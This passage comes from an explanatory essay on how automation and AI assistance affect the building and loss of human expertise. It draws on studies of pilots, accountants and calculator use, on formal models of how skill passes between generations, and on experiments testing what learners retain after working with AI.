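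The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who said their minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

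Recognising a failed instrument is a form of checking, and it was among the things that pilots did badly. This counts against the hope that supervising a machine preserves judgment and that only manual routine fades. The correlation between wandering thoughts and weaker skills suggests that keeping supervisors mentally involved could be a partial remedy, although pilots with weaker skills might instead find it harder to pay attention.

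Casner's team tested only sixteen pilots and had no earlier scores for them, so the study cannot prove that the pilots had once been better. All of them had learned to fly before they came to rely on a 747's automation. Any loss was therefore deskilling, and the study provides little evidence about pilots who never acquired the skill.

Hand-eye skills may not be as durable as Casner's study implies. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instrument readings. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, followed the approach path less accurately. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The results are compatible because Casner's graders looked for problems rather than small deviations, and a pilot can be less precise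 than a colleague but still fly acceptably.

### Rules that require practice

US aviation regulators require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to fly passengers. This rule protects a minimum of handling skill, but a pilot can meet it while automation does nearly everything between take-off and the final approach.

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert on manual flying after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. The agency warned that continuous use of automatic systems does not reinforce a pilot's manual skills, and it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. The alert was advisory, but the FAA adopted a binding training rule later that year. Since March 2019 airlines have had to train pilots in a simulator to fly slowly by hand, fly manual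 departures and arrivals on instruments, and cope with unreliable airspeed readings.

The last exercise is the most relevant to Casner's findings, because the pilot must work out which instruments to trust. In 2022 the FAA published broader guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path. It treats manual flying and monitoring automation as parts of one job and recommends that airlines write policies for both.

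Whether pilots get enough practice is harder to establish. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Aviation had trouble measuring manual flying even with flight recorders, compulsory simulator sessions and a powerful regulator, and hospitals and law firms have much less information about how often their staff practise.

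The US Navy's training in celestial navigation is a simpler example of a practice requirement that lapsed and returned. The Naval Academy dropped its course in the late 1990s, and the Navy ended training in the fleet in 2006. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy resumed basic instruction in 2015. The Navy brought the training back because satellite navigation is vulnerable, and did not first measure how far officers' skills had declined.

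Restoring celestial navigation was fairly easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and international standards still required merchant officers to learn it. A few hours of classes can teach a midshipman how a sextant fix works, but not how to take one quickly or accurately on a moving deck. The Naval Academy was restoring a basic understanding that the Navy could build on if needed.

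### The accountants who lost their software

Simulators are rare in office work, and few firms switch off a working system to see what their staff remember. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, the researcher who expects trouble for future programmers and accountants, found a firm that had in effect done this. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), which he wrote with four colleagues, describes the case.

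The accounting firm had used software for more than a decade to manage clients' fixed assets, such as machinery and vehicles. If a client buys a van that should last five years and sells it in the third, for example, the accountant has to spread the cost over the years of use, take the van off the books at the right value, and record a gain or loss on the sale. The software did most of this automatically. When the firm withdrew it, accountants found they no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves, although they had remained responsible for the results.

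Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues explain the loss as a loop. Accountants relied on software that usually worked, and became complacent. They paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own competence, and checked its output less carefully. As their understanding faded, they depended on the software more and became more complacent. The same thing happened at the level of the firm, because managers also took good results as a sign that everything was in order.

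The loss went unnoticed mainly because the firm ordinarily judged competence by finished work. Accountants could deliver a correct report whether they understood depreciation or only knew which buttons to press, so clients had no reason to complain. The accountants could also mistake familiarity with the software for knowledge of the subject, and nothing in their daily work corrected them. Withdrawing the software unintentionally gave them their first real test in years.

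This is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such skill loss is, and the researchers had to reconstruct the decline from people's accounts, without test scores from before the software arrived. An earlier, 2018 paper on the case also discusses how the staff recovered. Accountants have textbooks, standards and colleagues elsewhere, so a firm can relearn a procedure if it knows it has to. This firm went a decade without knowing, which is the more troubling part of the case.

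Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) found a similar pattern when they asked auditors from different firms to identify a client's main business risks. Auditors whose firms used more restrictive software, which leads the user through an audit step by step, identified fewer of the important risks than auditors with less restrictive software. The firms also differed in recruitment and training, so the software may not have caused the gap. Unlike the other studies, however, this design can detect knowledge that auditors never acquired as well as knowledge they have lost.

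### Why calculators did less harm than people feared

Pocket calculators are the best counterexample. From the 1970s, teachers and parents feared that children who used them would never learn arithmetic, an earlier form of the never-skilling argument. Education researchers tested this fear many times, often by comparing classes with and without calculators.

Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 research reports on calculator use in schools in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The important results come from tests taken without calculators, because having a calculator would itself improve a child's long division. In every grade except Grade 4, average students who had used calculators alongside traditional teaching did somewhat better with pencil and paper than students who had not, both on routine exercises and in problem solving. In Grade 4, when American children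 are nine or ten, sustained calculator use appeared to hinder basic skills.

Ellington (2003) repeated the analysis with 54 studies. Students' skills improved when they could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no case in which calculators had hindered the development of mathematical skills. This finding is weaker than Hembree and Dessart's, but it still contradicts the fear that calculators erode skills. She also called for more research on whether students retained their skills after the teaching ended, the question that matters most for a claim about cohorts.

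A stricter review by the US government's National Mathematics Advisory Panel (2008) found only 11 studies that met its standards, all but one at least twenty years old. These studies indicated that calculators had little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over periods of up to a year. The panel still worried that calculators might keep young children from becoming fluent in arithmetic. The benefits reported in the older meta-analyses may therefore partly reflect weak studies, but neither those meta-analyses nor the panel found the general collapse in arithmetic that critics had predicted.

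The teaching probably explains much of this. In Hembree and Dessart's main result, children used calculators alongside traditional instruction. Their teachers still explained what multiplication is, set exercises on paper and corrected them. The calculator replaced only some of the practice, and the children knew that they might have to manage without it. These studies therefore don't show what would happen if a school handed out calculators and stopped teaching arithmetic.

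Timing also seems to matter. *When Generating Answers Benefits Arithmetic Skill* (Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz, 2008) describes an experiment in which American third-graders spent a class period on multiplication problems, some working out the answers and others reading them from a calculator. Among children who knew little multiplication beforehand, those who had worked out the answers did better on a later test. This advantage shrank as prior knowledge increased. The experiment was short, but it fits the Grade 4 exception and suggests that a tool does most harm to learners who have not yet acquired the skill it replaces. If so, a hospital or law firm would do better to restrict AI in the first year or two of training than to ration it equally for everyone.

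Calculators may also be a poor guide to AI. A calculator does the arithmetic, but the student has to decide which numbers to enter and whether to add or multiply them. An AI system can take the whole problem as written and return a solution with an explanation, so the student may not decide anything. Calculators are also almost perfectly reliable, so a school can ignore their mistakes and concentrate on whether children understand the question.

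In *When Calculators Lie* (2019), LaCour, Cantú and Davis gave college students an on-screen calculator that secretly returned wrong answers to certain problems. They watched for signs of suspicion, such as repeating a calculation or overriding the result. When the calculator added 15% to an answer, very few students became suspicious. In a second study, some answers were off by 120% and others had the wrong sign. Students with better number skills used the calculator as readily as the others did, but were more likely to notice that something was wrong.

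## Formal models of how expertise passes between generations

The learning curves that economists fitted to shipyards and aircraft factories treat experience as a single stock belonging to a firm. They don't include teachers or pupils, so they can't show what happens when one generation retires and the next has learned less. Anthropologists and economists have built other models that follow skill from person to person. These models don't forecast what will happen to any profession, but they show what someone must assume to conclude that expertise will decline.

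### Copying the best practitioner

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich wanted to explain how a society could lose useful skills even if everyone tried to learn from the best person available.

Suppose a community has one outstanding maker of fishing nets and N learners who all copy her. Most end up less skilled than she is, but a lucky or clever one may surpass her. The next generation copies whoever is best. Skill rises over time if the best pupil is usually better than the old master, and falls if even the best pupil is usually worse.

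Henrich described the pupils' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The copying loss, α, is how far the typical pupil falls short of the master, and β is the spread of the pupils' results. The best of N results drawn from such a curve lies, on average, β(ε + ln N) above the typical one, where ε is about 0.577 and ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting the copying loss gives the average change in skill per generation:

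mean change in skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Setting the change to zero and solving for N gives the population at which skill just holds steady:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

If the copying loss is seven times the spread, N* is exp(6.423), or about 616 learners. For an easier skill, where the loss is five times the spread, N* is about 83. A community of 300 would therefore get better at the easier skill, while its ability at the harder one would fall by about 0.7β per generation.

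Because the model uses the logarithm of N, halving the number of learners lowers the change in skill per generation by 0.69β, whatever the community's size. Raising the copying loss from 7β to 8β lowers it by β. A tool that makes novices learn badly can therefore do more damage than a large cut in their numbers. Making everyone's results more alike also does damage, because fewer pupils surpass the master when β is smaller.

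The formula assumes that every learner can find and copy the best practitioner in the profession. Under that assumption, a profession with 300,000 learners would lose a skill only if the copying loss were more than about 13 times the spread, so law and medicine look safer than a specialism as small as Fogbank production. In practice, a trainee doctor mostly copies the senior doctors on her own ward, so the relevant N may be a few dozen.

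### The dispute over Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. According to Henrich, its people lost valuable skills over roughly the next 8,000 years, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs. He argues that isolation left too few learners to sustain the hardest skills but enough to sustain the easier ones.

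Critics have questioned both the mathematics and the history. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports Read's objection that some small populations keep up very complex technologies, and notes that Henrich replied. It also cites work by Bentley and O'Brien, who found a much weaker effect of population size under more realistic assumptions. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) changed the model's assumptions about how skill is distributed and how carefully people choose whom to copy, and found that it largely held up. However, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, showed that population size matters much less under Herbert Simon's definition of complexity, and that the available evidence isn't enough to determine which definition is right.

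In 2016 Vaesen and three colleagues concluded that archaeologists should have little confidence that population size explains past changes in technology. Henrich and others replied that these critics had ignored findings that link population size to rates of innovation. The Tasmanian decline that the model is meant to explain may also not have happened. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeological record which argues that Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including clothes and canoes.

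Tests elsewhere have produced conflicting results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had richer and more complex toolkits. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a 2019 experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing those of earlier participants. Planes flew further over the generations if each person saw one predecessor's work, but not if they saw the work of two or four. The extra examples may have been too much to take in.

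Tests of unaided performance can measure copying directly if all the trainees learned from the same expert, so a profession doesn't need to settle what happened in Tasmania. If the typical trainee taught with AI did no worse on these tests, and the best trainees were as good as ever, the formula would give no reason to expect a loss.

### Which experts the novices learn from

In a labour market, the best experts take on only a few juniors, and somebody has to pay for the teaching. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) builds a model of economic growth around these two facts. Ide published the paper in August 2025 and had revised it considerably by June 2026.

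In the June 2026 version, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert's project has N routine tasks (N previously counted people), and machines can do I of them. She hires N − I novices to do the rest. A novice learns exactly the skill of the expert she works with and later passes it on in the same way.

Each expert who runs a project needs more than one novice, and there are only as many novices as experts, so some experts get none. These are the least skilled, and their knowledge dies with them. The best experts each leave several successors. Average skill therefore rises, and output eventually grows each generation by the factor

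1 + g = (N − I)^θ

where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. With these values, each active expert trains 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30% per generation. If machines take over another half of a task, each expert trains 1.2 novices and growth falls to about 10%. Output initially rises by 68%, mainly because machines in this example are twice as productive as novices, but after three generations the slower growth has cancelled this gain. Ide chose these numbers to make the graphs readable, so they don't estimate the size of the effect in a real economy.

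In this example, the best experts need fewer novices, but nobody loses a job because the novices they turn away work for weaker experts who previously had none. Those novices learn less and become weaker teachers. Junior employment in a profession could therefore stay steady, and every junior could get plenty of practice, while its future experts got worse.

The best experts may allow this, even though novices are eager to learn from them, because a novice can pay for her training only by accepting a low wage. She has no savings, and no bank will lend against tacit knowledge, which it cannot inspect or repossess. The wage cannot go below zero, though in practice "zero" can mean modest pay for very long hours. Once the wage reaches that floor, an expert choosing between a free novice and a more productive machine takes the machine. He has no reason to consider what the training would have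 been worth to her or to the people she would have trained. In the model, automation can therefore leave society worse off, provided that society gives enough weight to future income.

Ide suggests that the wage floor helps explain why firms such as McKinsey and Goldman Sachs accept about 1% of applicants or fewer, though he grants that these firms also screen for ability.

### When the best experts take on more novices

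The result reverses if automation lets top experts supervise many more projects. For example, a law partner might have 40 hours a month for supervision. If each case has eight tasks, each done by a different junior who needs an hour of the partner's time, she can handle five cases and train 40 juniors.

If AI takes over four of the eight tasks and needs no supervision, each case takes her four hours. She can then handle ten cases with four juniors on each, so she still trains 40. If she has to spend a quarter of an hour checking each AI task, a case takes five hours and she trains only 32. She can train more than 40 only if AI also makes the remaining juniors quicker to supervise. If each junior needs only half an hour and she still checks the AI tasks, a case takes three hours and she can train about 53.

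These figures are invented, but the same result holds in the general version in Ide's paper. If supervision times simply add up, the time automation saves never makes up for the junior posts it removes. He believes displacement has been the stronger effect of generative AI so far, and cites falls in junior employment, but he acknowledges that this evidence doesn't show where the displaced juniors went, which is what his model is about.

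The paper gives several other reasons for optimism. A technology that creates new work for novices raises growth. Automating tasks that never exposed novices to the expert's judgment does not harm their training, so a hospital that automates form-filling could get the opposite result from one that automates first diagnoses. An expert with fewer novices may also teach each of them better.

For the growth estimates in the August 2025 version, Ide assumed growth of 2% a year, twenty years as a novice and twenty as an expert, and that about two thirds of growth came from passing on tacit knowledge. Under these assumptions, automating 5% of entry-level tasks cut annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, leaving output after a century roughly 4% lower than without automation. Automating 30% cut annual growth by about 0.35 points, leaving output roughly 20% lower. Ide described this as neither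 a formal calibration nor a forecast, and it left out any new kinds of junior work. The estimates do not appear in the abstract or main text of the June 2026 version. Its baseline model also no longer includes novices learning from their own ideas, so the old figures should not be applied to the new model.

The decisive assumption is that automation moves novices away from the best teachers. Some indirect evidence suggests this would matter if it happened. Ide cites research finding that economists who finished their training in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. To test the assumption, researchers would need records that link each junior to a supervisor before and after a firm adopts AI. If juniors work under equally good supervisors after adoption, or the best supervisors take on more of them, this mechanism isn't operating.

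### When training a junior stops paying

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models the bargain between one senior and one junior. The junior cannot pay for her training in advance and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so she pays by accepting a wage below the value of her work. The senior has a motive to teach slowly, because the junior will leave once she has learned everything the senior can teach.

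AI does beginners' tasks almost for free, so a junior who knows less than the AI has nothing to offer in exchange for training. But AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives the junior more reason to stay. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo calls these opposing effects "a race between the two".

The outcome depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio, a graduate's output with AI divided by what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e, about 2.718, apprenticeships are certain to be at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below e, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it. (Another version of *Training in the Age of AI* replaces AI's output in the ratio with that of a novice who knows just enough to beat it.)

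A stripped-down version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Let a trained person produce X a year, let r be the interest rate, and let unpaid training last T years. A junior who can already produce x could leave and earn x a year from now on, or stay until the end and then earn X. At time t she stays only if

x ≤ X·exp(−r(T − t))

The senior wants her to be as productive as possible without leaving, so he teaches her just fast enough for x to equal this limit. Her output then grows at the rate r until it reaches X. The senior's total profit, discounted to the start, is X·T·exp(−rT), which is largest when T = 1/r. Over that time, her output grows by a factor of e.

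The senior's ideal apprentice therefore starts at 1/e, or about 37%, of an expert's output. At an interest rate of 10%, she trains for ten years. An AI system that produces less than 37% of an expert's output on its own doesn't change this plan. If the AI reaches 50%, the apprentice has to start at 50% to be of any use, and training lasts about seven years. At 90%, training lasts about one year and the senior's profit falls by roughly three quarters, which may leave too little to make hiring her worth the trouble.

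In this simple version, training is shorter and the junior still ends up fully trained, but it assumes that she can start at the AI's level, as if the senior could teach her everything below it on the first day. That knowledge includes the fundamentals, which novices have usually learned by doing the simple work that AI now does. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that universities could bring students up to a level where they add more than AI does alone. This may be possible, but it becomes harder each time AI improves.

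The bargain also depends on juniors having no other way to pay for their training. Training may survive a low ratio if a government subsidises it, or if a firm can require trainees to stay on for some years at lower pay. To test the theory, firms would have to compare what AI produces alone with what newly qualified staff produce using it. The theory would be wrong if training periods stayed long for years in professions where the ratio was well below e and there were no subsidies or such contracts. It would also be wrong if AI caused training to collapse where the ratio was well above e.

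### Why no firm wants to train alone

Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains the economist Gary Becker's argument that firms won't pay to teach general skills because competitors can hire the trainees afterwards. Firms solved this by having juniors bring in revenue while they learned. A law firm, for example, could charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm may have to pay for the associate's training itself.

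In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) applies the same logic to a whole profession. He compares its pool of experts to a shared pasture, which every herder has a reason to overgraze. A firm that cuts a training post keeps the entire saving, while every firm that hires experts shares the eventual loss.

His paper has no equations, but arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose a profession has 100 firms, and cutting one training post saves a firm $50,000 but later costs the profession $200,000, spread evenly over all the firms. The firm that cuts the post bears only $2,000 of that cost, so it is $48,000 better off. If all 100 firms do the same, each saves $50,000 and loses $200,000. Any firm that keeps its post while the others cut theirs is even worse off, because it loses $198,000 and saves nothing.

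This incentive existed long before AI, but firms still trained people because, in the bargain Garicano and Rayo describe, the juniors' own work paid for the training. Lovett's argument is therefore most convincing for professions in which AI has taken over the work that juniors used to bill for, and much less convincing where juniors' work still pays for their training.

Lovett also suggests why a profession might not notice its expertise being depleted. Fishermen on an overfished sea see their catches shrink, but a profession's existing experts go on checking AI output competently, so everything looks stable until they retire. He considers it well established that people's performance with AI can differ from their ability without it, but he calls the depletion of a whole profession a "structural prediction" and "not an observed outcome".

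Lovett doesn't think it is inevitable either. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, documented many communities that preserved shared resources by agreeing on rules and enforcing them. A licensing body could do something similar by requiring supervised practice without AI, which would bind every firm equally. Lovett expects the most trouble in professions without a strong licensing body.

His argument holds only if AI does the work novices learn from, schools cannot easily replace that work, firms draw on a common pool of experts, and AI still needs human oversight. He predicts little effect in nursing or the building trades, where people learn through physical practice, and a larger effect in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and train people on the job. Researchers could check whether training posts disappear in that pattern, and could also track the pay of mid-career experts. If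 firms cut training for a decade and still found experienced people as easily and cheaply as before, either the pool was not shrinking or firms no longer needed it.

### When AI weakens the reason to learn

The apprenticeship models and the shared-pool argument are about whether anyone will teach. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model whether people will make the effort to learn. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) describe and criticise this model in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, which has almost the same title as Lovett's paper.

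A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns something about her patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. She receives only the first benefit, so even without AI she makes less effort than would be best for everyone. When an accurate AI system gives her the answer for this patient, she has less reason to work it out herself. The patient may be better off, but the case adds nothing to general medical knowledge. People need that knowledge to make sense of advice about a particular case, and AI draws on it too, so the AI's advice also eventually becomes less valuable.

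Kallel and El Louadi reduce the mechanism to a simple equation of their own, which leaves out much of the original mathematics:

general knowledge next year = (1 − δ) × general knowledge now + λ × average effort

Here δ is the share of knowledge that a profession loses each year, and λ is how much knowledge each unit of effort adds. Knowledge stops changing when it equals λ × effort ÷ δ, so a lasting 30% fall in effort eventually reduces shared knowledge by 30%. The loss is larger if people with less general knowledge also find learning less rewarding. If δ were 5% a year, only half of the loss would have happened after about 13 years, and such a slow decline would be easy to miss.

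If people cut their effort sharply as AI improves, the profession can pass a tipping point and end up with little general knowledge. More accurate AI then helps society up to a certain level of accuracy and harms it beyond that. This collapse may not happen if professional norms or curiosity keep people working at problems, so Kallel and El Louadi are right to reject popular accounts that treat the result as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge.

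The model's result therefore depends crucially on how strongly effort responds to AI, which the original paper does not estimate, according to Kallel and El Louadi. The best evidence they cite is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that effort fell, but programmers may have moved their discussions to private channels or spent the time they saved on harder problems. The mechanism would fail if people regularly put the time AI saves them into work that adds to shared knowledge.

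The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This could become false if AI systems become able to discover and publish reliable results. But the doctor would still have to make the effort to understand those results before she could use them to question a diagnosis.

Ide's August 2025 model included a similar effect. AI assistants made up for some of what people had failed to learn as novices, but also gave novices less reason to learn it. In the June 2026 version, Ide leaves AI's effect on learning to future work.

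### Output and checking ability

Most of these models do not address the ability to check work. Henrich's concerns skill at making things, Ide's concerns output and growth, and Garicano and Rayo's concerns whether training pays. The model by Acemoglu and his co-authors comes closer, because a person in it needs general knowledge to interpret the AI's advice, but it measures the quality of decisions.

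Only Lovett makes checking central. His "Validation Tether" is essentially the third link of the claim, and he supports it with existing literature rather than a new test. Ide remarks in a footnote that people would still have to judge when AI output is reliable, even if much of today's tacit knowledge became obsolete. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that fundamental principles help people judge AI's work. Both remarks are plausible, but neither follows from the mathematics.

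Slower growth in one of these models is therefore not evidence that professionals will miss more errors. Growth could slow because good new methods spread more slowly through accounting, even if every accountant could still spot a van depreciated over the wrong number of years. Output can also stay steady while checking ability declines, as it did at the accounting firm before it withdrew its software.

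Henrich's formula does suggest one reason why checking ability could be especially fragile. It relies on learners knowing whom to copy. People can see who makes the best nets, and the novices in Ide's model know exactly how productive each expert is. A good checker is harder to identify, because her successes are mistakes that never reached a client. If learners could not tell who was best and each copied a colleague at random, the benefit of a large population would disappear, and the formula would become

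mean change in skill = −α + βε

With a copying loss of seven times the spread, skill would fall by about 6.4β per generation, whether the profession had 300 people or 300,000. Real learners know more than this about who is skilled, since colleagues have reputations and some mistakes are discovered. But a firm that regularly planted errors and told its juniors who had caught them would give them a much better idea of whom to learn from.

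## Experiments on what people learn when AI helps them

Several models of how expertise passes between generations assume that novices learn less when AI does part of their work. Experiments can check this directly by testing learners without AI at the end. The evidence is stronger if researchers randomly assign who learns with AI, because hurried or struggling learners may be the most likely to use it. Researchers who simply compared users with non-users could mistake that difference for an effect of the tool.

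As in the calculator studies, the important scores are from the test without the tool. Researchers often report the gap between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A loss of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile of her class to about the 42nd.

### What practice does

Cash and colleagues argue that AI might lower these scores by replacing practice. People learn to do arithmetic or fly an aircraft by practising, so learners who hand that practice to AI miss what would have built the skill. People also need practice to keep a skill, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Never-skilling and deskilling would then both result from a lack of practice, at different stages of a career.

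Knowledge, meaning information a person can recall, is a little different because people can get it by reading. AI may find or explain things they would have missed, but it may also lead them to put in less effort. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun (2025) in which people read up on a topic with either Google or AI and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used AI spent less time on the topic and learned less, and raters found their advice less helpful.

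On this account, the effect of AI depends on how much of the practice it replaces. A student with a maths problem can submit the AI's answer unread, study its solution, or ask only how to start. Submitting the answer gives her hardly any practice, while asking only how to start still gives her quite a lot.

### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects learning among 52 software developers. Anthropic supported the project. The developers had to learn Trio, which none of them had used before. Trio, a library of ready-made code for the programming language Python, lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server.

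They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and code that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, that had access to their code and could write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding Trio's main ideas. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because anyone can look up the exact syntax.

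The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, although they call it 17%. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, but the sample was small, and a rough calculation suggests the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

AI did not clearly save time either. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

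The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Of the quiz questions, these come closest to measuring the ability to check code. The likely reason for the gap is that the typical developer without AI had to fix three errors during the tasks, while the typical developer with AI ran into only one. Many of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them taught the ideas that the quiz covered. The gap was smallest on code reading, which reviewers also need. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown by question type in advance.

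They also watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

| How the developers used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or verify code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
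| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers who had no AI. Asking for explanations may not be why they did as well, because Shen and Tamkin observed these patterns and did not assign them, and better or more curious programmers may be more likely to ask how something works. Some of the groups are also tiny. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it, which suggests that thinking matters more than typing.

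The paper's table lists 29 of the 52 participants as having coded for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes the group as "mostly junior". The trial is therefore mainly evidence about experienced programmers learning a new tool with AI, and they could draw on fundamentals that novices lack. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience, but only four participants had coded for three years or less, too few to show whether novices lose more.

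### Practice problems and giving up

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three larger experiments on 1,222 American adults recruited online, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the right answer by typing a single word. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People could skip any problem, and skipping or answering wrongly did not affect their pay.

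People who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Almost anyone could solve three with AI, so this rule tended to remove more weak participants from the comparison group than from the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this by testing people on three easy fraction problems before they had any AI. The difference in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% with earlier AI use against 77% without), and the difference in problems skipped was small enough to be due to chance (10% against 7%). In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for people who had not.

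The evidence that people perform worse without AI after using it is therefore fairly strong, and the evidence that they persist less is somewhat weaker. Giving up doesn't explain the whole gap in performance, because in the second experiment people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fast answers make unaided work feel slower than it should and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Some people may simply have resented losing the tool, although the comparison group in the later experiments also lost a sidebar, whose contents were less useful.

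After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. Their high score can hardly be due to the AI, so they were probably more able or more diligent than the rest, although this had not shown up on the easy pretest. The same kind of difference could explain why people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers.

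An earlier trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It had four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input to guide pupils with hints instead of giving them the answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

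Pupils who had practised with GPT Base later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than pupils who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues think these pupils had used it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely removed the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than pupils with textbooks. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor used teachers' input and withheld answers, so the trial can't show which of these differences protected the pupils.

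### Trials that found no harm or a gain

Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota Law School registered a prediction before their trial that AI would weaken law students' understanding. In April 2026, they published results showing the opposite.

In the study, about 100 second- and third-year students worked on a problem about servitudes on personal property, restrictions that stay with an object when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, describes the four tasks. Students first had up to 75 minutes to write a memo explaining the rule, using five legal sources. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this task. Everyone then had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions from memory. Next, they had up to an hour to write a second memo without AI, applying the rule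 to a client's case. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that AI improved students' first memo by 50% to 70% and saved time. Students who had used AI did no worse when answering questions from memory and wrote better second memos. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360 that AI had helped them understand the legal framework better.

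Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used AI had better notes, which may explain their results. The second memo was therefore not a fully unaided test. The questions students answered from memory were a fairer test and showed no sign of harm, but six questions are too few to rule out a small loss.

In the last task, students with weak drafts often improved them with AI, while some with strong drafts made theirs worse. Capable students may have accepted bad suggestions. The decline could also be partly due to chance in the marking, because a memo that got a high mark by luck the first time will tend to get a lower one the second time. Every student used AI for the revision, so the study had no comparison group to separate the two explanations.

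Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, provide better evidence of a gain because they tested people again about a week later. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use AI and had ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o. About two thirds of them used it.

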